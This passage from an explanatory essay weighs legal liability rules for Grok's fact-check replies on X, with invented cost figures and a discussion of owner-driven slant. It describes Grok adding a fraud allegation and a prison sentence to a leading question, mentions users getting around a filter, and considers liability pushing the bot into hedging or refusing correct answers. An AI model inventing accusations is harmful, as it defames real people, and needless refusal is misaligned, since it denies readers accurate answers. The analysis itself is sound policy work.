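| Negligence | The operator pays if it omitted a reasonable check | Nobody can claim | The operator pays if it failed to guard against leading questions |
| Liability after notice | The operator pays only for repetitions | Nobody can claim | The operator pays only for repetitions |
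| Immunity with oversight | No compensation, but a regulator can demand better checks | A regulator can act on a pattern of errors | A regulator can test for the weakness, and the tenant may be liable |

Marta's case supports strict liability or negligence, since she did nothing to cause the error and the first reply may do most of the damage. Oversight is a better fit for the war video, because nobody can sue over it and even the harshest liability rule would therefore cost the company nothing.

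The landlord's case is harder because the tenant supplied part of the falsehood. If the tenant knew that the landlord had never been to prison, he should bear much of the blame. But Grok added the fraud allegation and the length of the sentence, and the operator could have foreseen such a question because so many users want Grok to back their side of an argument. A fair rule would let the landlord recover full damages from the operator, which could then claim a share from the tenant. The rule would also need an exception for people who arrange a leading question about themselves in order to sue.

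Notice-and-blocking works less well for leading questions on X than in a private chat. Volokh isn't very worried about users who deliberately get around a filter, because they will probably know the result is unreliable. On X, everyone else in the thread sees the result too, and many won't notice how the question produced it.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Harvard University's *Legal Theory* explains that economists often treat liability law as a way to minimise the combined cost of injuries and precautions. On this view, the law should put the loss on the party that can reduce this total at the lowest cost, which Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider".

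Suppose Grok accuses named people of wrongdoing in 1,000 replies a day, 1% of the accusations are false, and each false one does $2,000 of harm. The expected harm would be $20,000 a day (1,000 × 0.01 × $2,000).

The operator could use software to check that a source supports each accusation, at five cents a reply, or $50 a day. Suppose this stops six of the ten false accusations but also blocks 5% of the correct ones, or about 50 replies, each worth $20 to readers. The check would then cost about $1,050 a day in total and prevent $12,000 of harm. An operator that omitted it would be negligent under the Learned Hand test.

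Human review of the remaining 944 replies would cost about $4,700, at $5 each. If it caught two of the last four false accusations, it would prevent only $4,000 of harm, so skipping the review would not be negligent.

The people who ask Grok could each do ten minutes of research instead. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $3,300 a day, three times as much as the software check, and other readers would already have seen Grok's reply. The people Grok accuses can do almost nothing to prevent a wrong verdict. With these numbers, the operator is the cheapest cost avoider.

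The numbers are invented, but the operator's advantage doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The operator can cover every reply with one automatic check, while each user would have to repeat the research alone.

### Would liability silence the bot?

The main objection to liability is that it would make Grok hedge or refuse to answer, and readers would lose accurate corrections along with the errors. Matt Perault of the University of North Carolina warns that AI companies might have to narrow their products dramatically if any user could draw them into a long lawsuit. Nover notes that many had already restricted political or controversial answers in response to public criticism alone. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh adds that an AI probably can't tell reliably who is a public figure. Precautions meant to protect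 private people could therefore weaken its answers about politicians.

The example above shows when this objection is right. After the software check, about 940 correct accusations a day remain, worth $18,800 to readers at $20 each, along with four false ones that do $8,000 of harm. The replies therefore do more good than harm. But if the company earns only $1,000 a day from them, strict liability would lead it to stop answering, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only a small part of the benefit. Under negligence, it would keep answering, since it has already taken the reasonable precaution.

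If each correct reply were worth only $5, the benefit would fall to $4,700. The replies would then do more harm than good, and a negligence rule would wrongly allow them to continue. Nobody has measured what a correct verdict is worth to readers, although experiments have found that AI fact-checks can improve their beliefs.

A common reply to the objection, that the bot would stop answering mainly where it is unreliable, is partly right. An operator facing legal claims would have good reason to stop Grok from naming strangers in videos, which it often cannot do safely, while still letting it answer questions about well-documented convictions.

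Liability gives a company reason to avoid lawsuits, but the verdicts most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most likely to lead to lawsuits. Grok is especially unreliable about new war footage, where almost nobody can sue, so liability would do little to make it more cautious there. It might instead become most cautious about accusations against rich people with good lawyers, even when the accusations are true. Hedging can also mislead readers, since DeVerna and colleagues found that uncertain verdicts increased belief in false headlines.

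These effects are a reason for narrow liability. The operator could owe damages for Grok's false accusations against identifiable people if it cannot show that it ran a reasonable check, or if it lets Grok repeat an accusation after a well-supported complaint. The operator would not be liable for a reply such as "I found no evidence for this accusation", so Grok could still defend people against false claims. Regulators would handle errors without an identifiable victim, such as wrong verdicts on war footage.

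The opposite danger, that companies will face too little liability, may be greater. According to the first Jotwell review, many victims are likely to struggle to prove that a falsehood caused them any loss. The review also notes that Congress quickly passed Section 230 after the first signs that internet companies might be liable. A few large awards against AI companies could lead to similar legislation.

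### The owner's power over a judge of truth

Even a perfect liability rule would leave the owner with great influence over public debate. The owner decides which sources Grok's search relies on, which questions Grok declines, and whether it calls a half-right claim "mostly true" or "misleading". These choices can favour one side without producing any false statement about anyone.

Suppose users ask about 10,000 borderline political claims a day, and a new instruction changes 3% of the verdicts in one party's favour. That is 300 verdicts a day, or 9,000 in the month before an election. Each might be defensible on its own, and no court would have a case to hear. The rewritten instructions of 2025 show how quickly an owner can make such a change.

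Greater accuracy could strengthen this power. Volokh expects people to act on an AI's first answer more often as its answers become more reliable. If liability reduces Grok's errors, more people will trust it, and they will have less reason to look for a slant in its answers.

Newspaper owners have always had political influence too, and The Volokh Conspiracy argues that AI output deserves as much constitutional protection as The New York Times. An American government therefore probably couldn't order Grok to be neutral, and many people wouldn't trust it to define neutrality. But readers choose a newspaper and can compare it with others, while Grok's verdict appears under someone else's post, on a network whose owner also ranks the replies that disagree with it. Villanueva observes that platforms exercise this kind of authority through internal rules and their own discretion, without a clear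 legal framework, even when people use them to verify news of wars and disasters.

Two measures would address the slant more directly than damages. Auditors could give Grok matched claims about politicians from opposing parties, each backed by equally strong evidence, and publish any difference in its verdicts. X could also be required to let outside bots such as AskPerplexity answer in the same threads, and to rank their replies by the same rules as Grok's. Readers would then see more than one verdict, though they would still have to decide which to believe.

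Liability could work against this second measure. Volokh warns that the richest companies can insure themselves against claims, while smaller competitors may be unable to find insurance. A rule that treated all operators alike could drive the outside bots off X and leave its owner's chatbot as the only one judging posts there. Lower damages caps for small operators would reduce that risk, but the people their bots defame could recover less.
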